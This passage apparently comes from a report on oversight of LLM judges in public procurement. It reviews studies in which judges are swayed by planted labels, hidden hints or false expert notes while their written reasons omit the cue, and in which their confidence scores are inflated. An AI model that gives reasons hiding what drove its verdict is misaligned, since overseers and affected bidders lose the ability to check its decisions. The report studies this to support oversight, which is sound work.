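Public bodies elsewhere disagree about how much to record. The State of Oregon's policy document *Human in the loop documentation* (June 2026) mainly emphasizes a named person's responsibility. Before releasing AI output, the reviewer should be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me". Agencies must set out what reviewers check and who gives final approval, but they need a log of reviews only "if deemed appropriate". For many uses, an ordinary step such as signing a document or closing a ticket is enough.

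If the council followed this approach, the evaluator's signature on Alder Care's score of 4 might be the only record. It would show who was responsible for the score, but not which model produced it or whether she changed anything. The policy requires more detailed safeguards for higher-risk uses, and a large contract might well be one. Oregon also wants tools to give reviewers clear citations and enough explanation to follow how the tool reached its conclusions, whereas supporters of run records would rely on logs.

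Australia asks for more documentation. The Australian Government's guidance for its agencies, *Transparency and explainability*, tells them to document the models they use and their versions. It adds that prompts, inputs and raw outputs may count as official records under the Archives Act 1983, so agencies may have to keep them for a set period. If British law treated the council tool's records the same way, the evaluator could not delete a run just because she disliked its result.

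The Australian Government's technical standard for AI also ranks two kinds of explanation. Under its *Statement 5*, agencies "must" explain the system, including its capabilities and limitations, but only "should" explain its outputs to users. This is fairly close to the view that an organisation should know how its tool behaves before it considers the reasons for each verdict. However, an agency could describe its system at length without ever testing whether changing a name in the input changes the output.

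### What a record cannot explain

A council could keep a complete run record and still not know why Alder Care got a 4. The record would contain the bid, the instructions and the score, but only the model's own explanation would connect them, and supporters of records refuse to rely on that explanation. A losing bidder who asked for reasons could fairly complain if the council sent only a log file.

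A run record lets the council test what affected a score. If a rival suspects that Alder Care's name raised the score, the council can load the stored run and repeat it twenty times with the original name and twenty times with a different one. It can do the same with the promise on page 31 or the turnover figure. The expert in the Austrian credit case asked for a year's worth of scores for much the same reason. If the council has kept only a paragraph of reasons, nobody can test whether they are true.

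This reply is weaker if the supplier withdraws the model before a dispute ends, because a test on its successor would show only how the successor behaves. The council could require the supplier to keep the old version running until the time for challenges has passed, or use a model that it can download and store. It could also test the closest decisions straight away, while the model that made them is still in use.

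The council also has to guess what to change when it tests the tool. It will probably think to test names, but it may not think to test whether the tool favours long sentences or bids with coloured charts. Written explanations can give an auditor a reason to test one thing first. For example, a remark about a well-known provider in the stored reasoning trace is a reason to start with the name, though it doesn't prove that the name raised the score. An organisation that distrusts explanations therefore still has good reason to keep them in the record.

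The evaluator gains the least from run records and tests. She has to decide on Alder Care today, and she can't use a log that will help an auditor next year to work out whether the score of 4 is right. Tests before use can help her somewhat if someone passes on the results. If she knows that the tool tends to favour well-known names, she can take more care with those bids, but she still won't know whether this particular 4 is inflated.

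## Do written reasons name what moved the verdict?

If Alder Care's name raised its score, the easiest way for the evaluator to find out would be to read it in the rationale summary. The evaluator could then discount the name and reread the bid, without needing a log or a batch of test runs. Researchers have looked for such disclosures by adding irrelevant information to LLM judges' inputs and then reading the reasons the judges give.

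### The cue-swap test

In the basic test, researchers attach a label to each of two answers, such as "written by a human expert" to the first and "unknown source" to the second. They ask a judge which answer is better and record its verdict and reason. Then they swap the labels, leave the answers unchanged, and ask again. A judge that relies only on the text should choose the same answer both times. If it chooses the answer with the expert label both times, the label influenced the verdict, and a faithful reason would mention it.

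Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six models. They used 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of creative texts, mostly short stories. The invented labels gave each text's source, its date (1950 or 2025), or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The judge had to return its choice first and then a brief reason. Some of the results were:

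| Judge | Label | Texts | Net shift in choices (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Education | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Expert or unknown source | Factual | 18 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Ethnicity | Factual | 3 | 46% |

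Claude 3 Haiku strongly preferred whichever story had the 2025 label, but its written reasons never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in about half of the factual cases but still favoured the newer label.

The text of the paper defines the shift as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels change places, but the tables give a net difference, which is only the minimum share that flipped. Figures from an earlier study of two judges, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), illustrate this. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 per cent of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42 per cent of the time when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 points. It could be that 30 verdicts in 100 followed the newer label and none followed the older one, or that 40 followed the newer label and 10 followed the older one, in which case 50 verdicts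 flipped. In the same way, at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts on the stories must have flipped. Random flips tend to cancel out in a net figure, so noise is unlikely to explain a shift that large.

Written reasons can also name a factor that had little effect on the verdict. Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping that label hardly changed its choices. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measures how often models acknowledge a bias in their reasoning, warns that acknowledging a bias does not show that it drove the answer. If the council searched its tool's reasons for phrases like "well-known provider", it could raise false alarms as well as miss real cases.

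Some of these labels may be fair evidence. A scientific explanation from 1950 could easily be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown source. A judge could justify relying on the date for that reason, but a reader could assess that reasoning only if the judge wrote it down. The justification doesn't apply to short stories, where the labels had more effect on average (about 23 points, against 18 for factual answers) and judges mentioned them less often in their reasons (2 per cent of the time, against 10).

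### Judges released in 2026

All six of those judges are now old models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two from 2024. The researchers sent every original prompt twice to see how often the verdict changed through repetition alone, and counted only the changes beyond that level.

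Obvious cues affected the 2026 judges much less than the older pair. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older ones. Claims that most people preferred one answer, or that a famous AI model had written it, no longer produced a clear bias. But emotional tone, invented citations and padding still affected the new judges' verdicts. When the better answer contained padding or a fake citation, they tended to mark it down. This may sometimes be sound judgement, since a made-up citation is a reason to doubt an answer and an emotional rewrite may make it less clear.

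Lukassen and colleagues did not check whether the judges' explanations mentioned these cues. Their results suggest that a label like "written in 2025" would sway a current judge less, but not whether its explanation would mention the label if it did affect the verdict.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *Grounded but Not Immune*. They gave four judges the record of an AI agent's work on a task, along with tools for checking the result. They then added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The note overturned up to 40 per cent of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. They ran each version three times and took the majority verdict, so chance is unlikely to explain much of this.

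In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly, then deferred to the "expert" and failed the work. A panel of three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, classified 67 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75 per cent of Opus 4.7's own as cases like this, in which the judge stated the right conclusion and then abandoned it. In the rest, the judge invented evidence for the new verdict or stopped checking too early.

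An evaluator who read a whole record like this could notice the contradiction. She would be less likely to notice it from a two-sentence reason written after the reversal, and if that reason cited an invented finding, she would check the finding rather than the note. The council could also add a note like this by accident, by pasting an earlier reviewer's comments into the prompt. Even a remark from someone who admitted having "only skimmed" the work flipped about one correct verdict in ten.

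### Influences that nobody planted

Alder Care's name is a more ordinary cue than a fake expert's note. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the influence of such cues on seven models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model suggested features of the applications that might matter. The researchers used software to add or remove each feature, compared the decisions, and checked the reasoning wherever the decision changed. They counted a feature as unmentioned if at most 30 per cent of those responses cited it as a reason.

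Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that were identical except for religion, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the loan and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved it. Both explanations discuss something that a loan officer should consider, so neither would look suspicious alone.

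*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers an account of how this happens. As a model writes its reasoning, it repeatedly chooses which point to make next and how much weight to give it. A cue can slightly influence several of these choices without being mentioned in the text. For example, the model could call a thin absence plan "concise" because it came from a familiar firm.

These models' reasoning openly cited many features, so Arcuschin and colleagues discarded those from their search. The hidden effects they report for hiring were small, about 3 to 5 percentage points. But small effects are hard to find by other means. A 3.7-point effect would change about two decisions in 50, fewer than the four scores that changed by chance alone in the council's invented test of 50 bids.

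### Fixing the evidence before the score

One proposed remedy is to make the judge commit to its evidence before it can state a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three ways of asking five small open models which of two summaries of a document was better:

- Direct verdict: the judge chooses a summary and briefly explains the choice.
- Structured reasoning: the judge also receives four criteria, which are accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
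- Evidence first: the judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts. It can't edit these notes afterwards. It then scores both summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict.

In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. The summaries were labelled as if one came from an LLM and the other from older software. The judges first gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then learned the true labels. When they gave their verdict directly, they changed their minds in 76 to 85 per cent of cases. Structured reasoning hardly helped (76 to 82 per cent), but when they gave evidence before the verdict, they changed their minds in only 5 to 22 per cent of cases.

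Structured reasoning did worse than a direct verdict when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Padding moved 9 to 14 per cent of verdicts towards the longer summary under structured reasoning, 4 to 11 per cent under a direct verdict, and at most 2 per cent under evidence first. This may be because a list of criteria gives a judge more headings under which to praise extra words. Tapwal and colleagues similarly suggest that judges over-reward confident wording under criteria such as fluency. However, the printed prompt for structured reasoning still puts the verdict before the explanation, so these judges may have done little reasoning before they chose.

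The evidence-first results look better than they are, because those judges answered "tie" in 82 to 94 per cent of cases when no labels were shown, while the direct-verdict judges never did. "Tie" was usually the right answer: two people who checked 100 pairs gave it 94 and 92 times. But a judge that always answered "tie" would have passed the label test perfectly, just as a tool that gave every bid a 3 would pass a name-swap test, and the council needs a tool that can tell twenty bids apart. The study covers only one task, reports no confidence intervals and includes no repeat runs with different random seeds.

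A related remedy did little for a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Brown and colleagues made it work out the task's requirements for itself and cite an observation for each one, but the share of correct verdicts that the false note overturned fell only from 18 to 16 per cent. This checklist did not lock any evidence in advance, so it isn't a direct test of the evidence-first method. A single line warning the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the share to 5 per cent. However, the warning also reduced the share of originally wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30 to 12 per cent.

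The evidence-first method seems worth trying for the council, mainly because the evaluator can check the fixed notes. The cue could still influence those notes. In the printed prompt, the labels stay visible while the judge writes its notes, so they could affect which passages it quotes.

### Hidden hints and the defence of incomplete reasons

Researchers found similar omissions in step-by-step reasoning, usually called chain of thought (CoT), before they began to test judges for them. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues compared models' answers to similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* recounts that the feature changed the answers but did not appear in the written reasoning. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints to the answer in questions for newer models.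 The models often used the hints without mentioning them.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes that written reasoning should not be treated as an explanation of how a model works, and estimates that about a quarter of recent research papers that use such reasoning treat it that way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. A reason may leave out the hint and still be accurate about everything it includes.

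The best evidence for this defence comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems they had failed ten times out of ten, together with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore meant the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others were puzzles the model could solve only by writing out the steps.

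The clues that models left out of their written reasoning were mostly easy to use. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning, and in only three did the reasoning plausibly neither show the steps nor mention the clue. This helps explain why Chen, Benton and colleagues found models less faithful on harder questions (by 44 per cent for one model and 32 per cent for another, in relative terms). The questions were harder, but the hints were still easy to use. A commenter on LessWrong's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* similarly argued that the hidden step in such tests is tiny and that more complicated plans would have to appear in writing.

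Even when the written reasoning omitted a clue, its use was often detectable. METR gave another model the reasoning without the clue, and it recognised 99.3 per cent of the runs in which a clue had supplied the answer, while wrongly flagging about 4 per cent of the honest ones. In one example, a model fails to solve the problem and then credits the right answer to "divine inspiration". The study's main weakness is that the models often ignored the clues, so METR had to write an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably. That prompt may also have encouraged the models to mention the clues, although further tests with prompts that discouraged openness gave similar results.

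For Alder Care, the defence covers some influences on the score much better than others. If the tool has to work out staff turnover from three tables on different pages, it will probably need to write out the calculation, so a mistake should be visible in the trace. A familiar name can influence the score without any calculation, and it leaves no suspicious gap in the trace, because a bid has no single right answer that the model could suddenly produce without working for it. The name is therefore one of the easiest influences to omit, although it is the one the council most wants to know about.

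A model's written reasoning can affect its verdict and still be wrong or incomplete. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that a model can depend on its written steps to reach the right answer even when those steps give a wrong derivation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes whether the reasoning causes the answer from whether it includes everything in the prompt that matters, and points out that the first can be true without the second. For example, the tool's score for a bid might depend on its notes on staffing but also on the company's name, which it read on the cover page and left out of the notes. Models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes as "performative" reasoning.

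### Using a reason to predict the next verdict

Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because they change newer models' answers less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", and proposes a different test. If a reason describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

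They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five models, including some of the same 18, then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

> Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

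If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation removes 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent, of the errors. The actual gains, measured this way, ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model itself, not only about the case.

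However, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Some of the other failures may be due to chance, since each model answered each question only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that such tests should account for changes in models' answers and explanations between runs.

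These results fit the cue-swap tests. An explanation can improve predictions on average by naming the main considerations and still omit the one that matters in a particular case. If the council's tool cites a brief absence plan as the reason for a lost mark, the evaluator can reasonably expect a fuller plan to score higher, but she can't conclude that a less famous company would also have got a 4.

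### What reaches the evaluator

Most of the evidence in favour of written reasoning concerns full traces, which an evaluator may never see. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives developers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Anthropic's display settings include a model-written summary and an option with no readable reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared displayed summaries with the full reasoning and found that the summaries were about a fifth as long, and that one covered only the formatting of the answer.

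A summary that leaves out four-fifths of the reasoning may omit the sentence the evaluator needs, such as a remark about a well-known provider. Even faithful reasoning doesn't help her in that case, so METR's detection rate can't be assumed to hold for a short paragraph beside a score.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes whether a trace is visible from whether it reflects the model's computation and whether a reader can use it to reach the right conclusion. It adds that a reader's success proves little if the final answer alone would have been enough. The council could check this with its name-swap runs by giving one group of staff the scores and another the scores with the written reasons, then asking both to pick out the bids whose score had changed with the name. If the second group did no better, the reasons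 would not have helped staff find that bias, even if the reasons were accurate about the absence plan.

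## Do confidence scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones?

A confidence score could warn the evaluator about an inflated verdict even if the written reason never mentions the company's name, as long as scores are generally lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones. The evidence on this varies a good deal with the judge, how the tool obtains the score and, above all, the task.

### Judges that are about 90 per cent sure of everything

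Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested fourteen models available by August 2025 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake, so every pair has a definite right verdict. The table gives some of the results when the judge stated its own confidence. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

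| Judge | Verdicts that were right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 |

If a judge is overconfident at every level, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, adding the two columns gives an average confidence of between 82 and 95 per cent for every judge in the table. Mistral-Nemo was wrong four times out of five and apparently sounded at least as sure as Qwen3. (Guessing should get half of the pairs right, so the scoring probably counted some other outcomes, such as ties, as errors. That would exaggerate the gaps for the weakest judges.)

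Other ways of measuring confidence did not help much. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.39 when it stated its confidence, 0.45 when confidence was based on token probabilities, and 0.47 when it was based on how often the model gave the same verdict in ten runs.

Tian and colleagues also propose a measure of their own, the TH-Score, because users mostly act on very high or very low confidence and ECE averages over every level. In their main tests it counts only verdicts in the top or bottom tenth of the confidence scale:

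> TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in those two bands

If 60 per cent of a judge's verdicts fall in the bands and 80 per cent of those are right, the score is (e^0.3 − 1) × 60, or about 21. Qwen3 scored 17.5, GPT-4o 1.6 and Mistral-Nemo −11.6. However, the score depends mostly on accuracy. A judge that claimed 95 per cent confidence in every verdict and was right 77 per cent of the time would score 31, well above all fourteen models. It would be overconfident by 18 points, and its confidence could not help a user choose which verdicts to check.

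Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The more accurate judges in the study generally had smaller gaps, so current judges may well do better than these figures.

Inflated confidence scores can still contain some information. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge and human annotators each decided which of two stories was more like a third, and rated their confidence out of 5. The judge usually gave itself a 5. When it gave a 2 or 3, it agreed with the annotators no more often than chance. When it gave a 5 and the annotators were also confident, they agreed at least 94 per cent of the time. An evaluator should therefore check the verdicts rated 2 or 3, but most verdicts share the top rating, and the score doesn't help in choosing which of those to check next.

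Agreement between models is also an unreliable sign that a verdict is right when the criterion is subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 LLM judges with human raters on material in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was 58 to 66 per cent as high as people's agreement with each other. Most of that gap closed on the one criterion with a checkable answer. "Staff continuity" is partly subjective, so three models that all give Alder Care a 4 may have a preference in common that an experienced panel would not share.

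### What recalibration can repair

If the council knows the right scores for a sample of bids, it can replace an overconfident tool's confidence figures with more realistic ones. A common method, temperature scaling, shrinks the odds, for example by taking their square root. Odds of 9 to 1 then become 3 to 1, so "90%" becomes "75%", while "99%" becomes about "91%". Platt scaling is similar but can also shift all the figures up or down.

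Both methods normally leave the order of the figures unchanged, so the AUROC, which depends only on that order, stays exactly the same.

In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in English and sixteen African languages. On the main set of questions, stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages (an expected calibration error of 0.56 against 0.43), while the two were about equal in English. Token probability also separated right answers from wrong ones much less well in the African languages than in English (an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.82).

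Grimbly then calculated what share of questions a model could answer in each African language if it skipped enough of the ones it was least sure of to keep its error rate at its English level. The average was 7.6 per cent. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 51 per cent. Platt scaling cut the ECE of the token probabilities from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not increase the share of questions the models could answer at that error rate.

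It isn't clear that language itself weakens the confidence signal. The models were only half as accurate in the African languages, and confidence also ranks answers poorly on hard English questions, with the AUROC falling to 0.54 on the hardest tenth. When Grimbly compared questions of equal English difficulty, more than half of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate on the African versions. The study also tested models on answering questions rather than judging, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Even so, a public buyer that accepts bids in several languages should test its confidence figures separately in each.

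### Inflated confidence inside the model

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked inside two small models for the source of their inflated stated confidence. They took questions that a model had confidently answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the correct one, and traced which internal components changed its stated confidence. In each model, a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, raised stated confidence across three sets of questions. Adjusting ten of them cut one model's expected calibration error (ECE) on one set from 0.49 to 0.11.

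This suggests that some overconfidence comes from how a model reports its confidence, so correcting it may not require a more accurate model. But the adjustment that gave the other model its lowest ECE did not give it the best Brier score, which also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. Part of the drop in ECE may have come from giving every answer a similarly low confidence score. The models were also answering factual questions, not judging.

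### A fact-checking experiment in which routing worked

In 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that routing can work on a realistic task. Their fact-checking experiment used sentences from Gemini's answers to users. They measured the AI's confidence by the level of agreement among up to 50 runs. They also recruited 475 people online, who could search the web but had no AI help. Each sentence received 5.5 human ratings on average, and they used the majority rating.

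| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with AI confidence of 0.62 or below |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% right | 60.5% right |
| Human majority | 80.6% right | 71.3% right |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% right | 71.3% right |

The combination beat both the AI and the people. Its whole gain over the AI came from the 280 sentences, where people got about 30 more right than the AI did. That gain is 1.6 per cent of all the sentences and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012).

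The confidence figure was a fairly good guide to the AI's errors. The 280 sentences below the threshold were 15 per cent of the total but contained about 111 of the 236 errors, or nearly half. The other 125 or so errors had confidence above the threshold, so the combined system kept them.

The result may slightly overstate the benefit of routing because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since a range of other thresholds also produced one. A bigger problem for the council is that it has only one evaluator, while the study used the majority verdict of five or six raters. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time overall, 5.5 points below the majority. If they were also 5.5 points worse on the 280 sentences, sending each sentence to a single person would produce only about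 half the gain.

### Eight tasks in which it mostly didn't

A year later, Jain led a larger test, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). It used 3,957 items from eight datasets and judgements from 416 people. The tasks included answering factual questions, choosing the more sensitive of two replies, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and spotting deception or sabotage by an AI. The two main models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer.

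A perfect router, which picks a correct answer whenever either source has one, would have been right on 78.0 per cent of the items, well above Sonnet's 65.3 per cent and unassisted people's 62.5 per cent. The gain over Sonnet comes from the 12.7 per cent of items that people got right and Sonnet got wrong.

The real routers fell far short of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, rescaling method and pairing of model with people. In half of the pairings, the people had seen some form of AI help. For each combination, they chose the routing policy that did best on the test items, which should have inflated the results. The chosen policies still averaged 0.3 percentage points below the model alone or the people alone, whichever did better.

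The next table shows one simple policy applied to some of the test items. The policy compares agreement among five runs of Sonnet with agreement among the three unassisted human raters, and takes the answer from whichever group agreed more.

| Task | Sonnet | People | Combined | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions needing a web search | 81.2% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| Cultural knowledge | 72.8% | 71.0% | 74.2% | 83.7% |
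| Robot instructions | 78.3% | 84.7% | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| Deception by an AI | 46.6% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 61.5% |
| Fair treatment of groups | 84.5% | 37.9% | 79.3% | 91.4% |
| All eight datasets | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% | 79.1% |

Over all the test items, this policy scored 0.9 points higher than Sonnet alone. This is compatible with the average loss of 0.3 points, which covers many other combinations and compares each one with the better source on that dataset. On robot instructions, for example, the policy beat Sonnet by a point but fell more than five points short of the people. Comparing with the better source is a demanding standard, because an organisation rarely knows in advance which source that is. But even compared with Sonnet alone, the policy achieved less than a tenth of the gain that a perfect router would have made.

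In these tests, a right answer usually had higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. But AUROC describes only the model. Routing decisions also depend on whether a person would do better on the same item, and an item that is difficult for the model may be just as difficult for people.

### Why the two results differ

The most obvious difference is that Jain and colleagues studied one task. They knew how the AI's confidence behaved on that task, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's as the AI became less sure. In the later experiment, whether people did better than the AI at low confidence depended on the task. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people were right in more of the disagreements on cultural knowledge (33 to 17), but Sonnet was right in more of those on reasoning puzzles (17 to 11). Sending doubtful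 items to a person would therefore help on cultural knowledge but do harm on reasoning puzzles.

The table above fits this explanation. Routing helped Sonnet most on factual questions, the task closest to Jain and colleagues' own. But Gemini gained only 0.4 points on the same questions, perhaps because it was already well ahead of the people at 89.2 per cent.

Good calibration across several tasks combined can also hide errors within each. After rescaling, the pooled ECE in the study by Shi and colleagues was only 0.04 to 0.09, but the error within individual datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. Suppose the council's tool shows 70 per cent confidence for every verdict and is right on 90 per cent of home-care bids and 50 per cent of software bids. With equal numbers of each, it is right on 70 per cent overall and its pooled ECE is 0, yet its confidence is 20 points too low for home-care bids and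 20 points too high for software bids. A threshold fitted to the pooled verdicts would likewise send too many home-care bids to the evaluator or too few software bids.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another, using thirteen judges and eight kinds of task, from maths to summaries. Platt scaling fitted on one task did harm in 34 per cent of cases when applied to a different task. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled items from the new task did harm in 9 per cent.

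Similar accuracy on the two tasks did not reliably show that the old correction would still work. For example, a judge could be right on 80 per cent of both software and road-building bids, but make its errors with low confidence on the software bids and high confidence on the road-building bids. Most of the judges in this study were small, and each test set had only 24 items, so the exact rates are uncertain. But scoring 16 bids by hand for each new type of contract takes so little work that the council should probably do it.

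Confidently wrong verdicts never reach a person, and neither better calibration nor a better threshold solves this problem. On unsafe instructions to the robot, the router kept the model's answer when the model gave five identical answers and people were also unanimous. This blocked 39 correct human answers for Sonnet and 18 for Gemini. Policies that fitted a rule to past data could be worse. One chose Gemini's answer every time and missed all 418 items on which people would have corrected it.

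Using five runs may be part of the problem, because five runs can produce only a few levels of agreement. Fifty runs can separate an answer that comes up 80 per cent of the time from one that comes up 98 per cent of the time. But more runs can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently. In a separate test by Shi and colleagues, a smaller model gave the same answer in all five runs on 62 per cent of items about sabotage, and agreement between runs had an AUROC of only 0.56. A version of the model that they trained to predict whether its own answers were right did better, at 0.67, but was still far from reliable.

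The choice of tasks probably matters too. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent, to leave room for people to contribute. Grimbly's results suggest that confidence ranks answers poorly on hard questions, so choosing such datasets may have made routing more difficult. The two experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the results. For the council, a set of home-care bids alone is more like the first experiment's material, but the subjective criteria are more like some of the tasks in the second.

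To check whether routing would catch a bias towards well-known names, the council can compare confidence on bids whose scores changed in the name-swap test with confidence on the rest. If confidence is similar in both groups, routing would not catch the bias.

### How often ranges contain the human score

Conformal prediction avoids some of these problems by giving a range, such as "3 to 5", whose width is based on the tool's past errors. Sheng and colleagues tested nine such methods with three LLM judges that scored from 1 to 5, so a range could be at most 4 points wide. They aimed for ranges that would contain the human score 90 per cent of the time. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with two of the methods: R2CCP, which they found the best compromise between coverage and width, and CQR, which is more cautious.

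| What the judge scored | R2CCP: contained the human score | R2CCP: average width | CQR: contained the human score | CQR: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, for consistency | 92% | 0.7 | 95% | 1.2 |
| Summaries, for coherence | 93% | 2.6 | 95% | 2.9 |
| Reasoning about everyday situations | 89% | 2.9 | 95% | 3.5 |
| Reasoning about a written passage | 89% | 2.4 | 97% | 3.8 |
| Reasoning in maths problems | 87% | 2.1 | 96% | 3.5 |

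These figures include an adjustment that moves each end of a range to a score that raters could give. Without it, R2CCP's ranges contained the human score only about 85 per cent of the time on the three reasoning tasks. Even with the adjustment, one method's ranges for the fluency of summaries contained the human score just 14 per cent of the time.

Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning sets, with about 200 items each, were too small for good calibration. But under the formal guarantee, a small sample should make coverage vary more without lowering its average. The coverage figures are averages over 30 random splits, so some of the methods, as run, probably did not meet the guarantee's conditions. The council should therefore measure coverage on its own bids, even if a supplier promises 90 per cent.

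A narrow range doesn't always mean that the judge can tell good work from bad. GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores were wrong by almost 2 points on average, while the midpoint of the R2CCP range was wrong by only about half a point. Yet the midpoints matched people's ranking of the summaries only loosely, with a correlation of about 0.33. The method had mostly corrected a judge that was consistently too harsh or too generous. If nearly all the bids deserve a 4, a tool could produce accurate, narrow ranges without being able to pick out the weak one.

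Pooling the judges' ranges made little difference. Liu combined the ranges from the same three judges, and on most tests the coverage and width were almost exactly the average of the judges' individual results. With CQR on passage reasoning, the pooled ranges were still 3.8 points wide, so they excluded almost nothing. If Alder Care's bid got a range that wide, the council would learn only that someone had to read the bid.

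## Do citations and attributions point to the input that was used?

If the range around Alder Care's score is so wide that an evaluator has to read the bid, a citation at least gives her a place to start. She can check in a minute whether the promise on page 31 supports the tool's reason, but she can't tell from reading it whether the promise affected the score of 4.

A page of the bid can support a claim even if the model didn't use that page to write it. Suppose Alder Care once published its staff turnover online, and that web page was in the model's training data. The model could then write "9 per cent" from memory and cite page 44, which gives the same figure. Page 44 supports the claim either way, so to find out whether the model used it, the council has to change the figure there and run the tool again.

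### Asking the model what it relied on

Reruns cost money, so the council might prefer to ask the tool what it used. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Did the Model Use That?* with eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models answered 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each accompanied by a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They had to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information it depended on, or "none".

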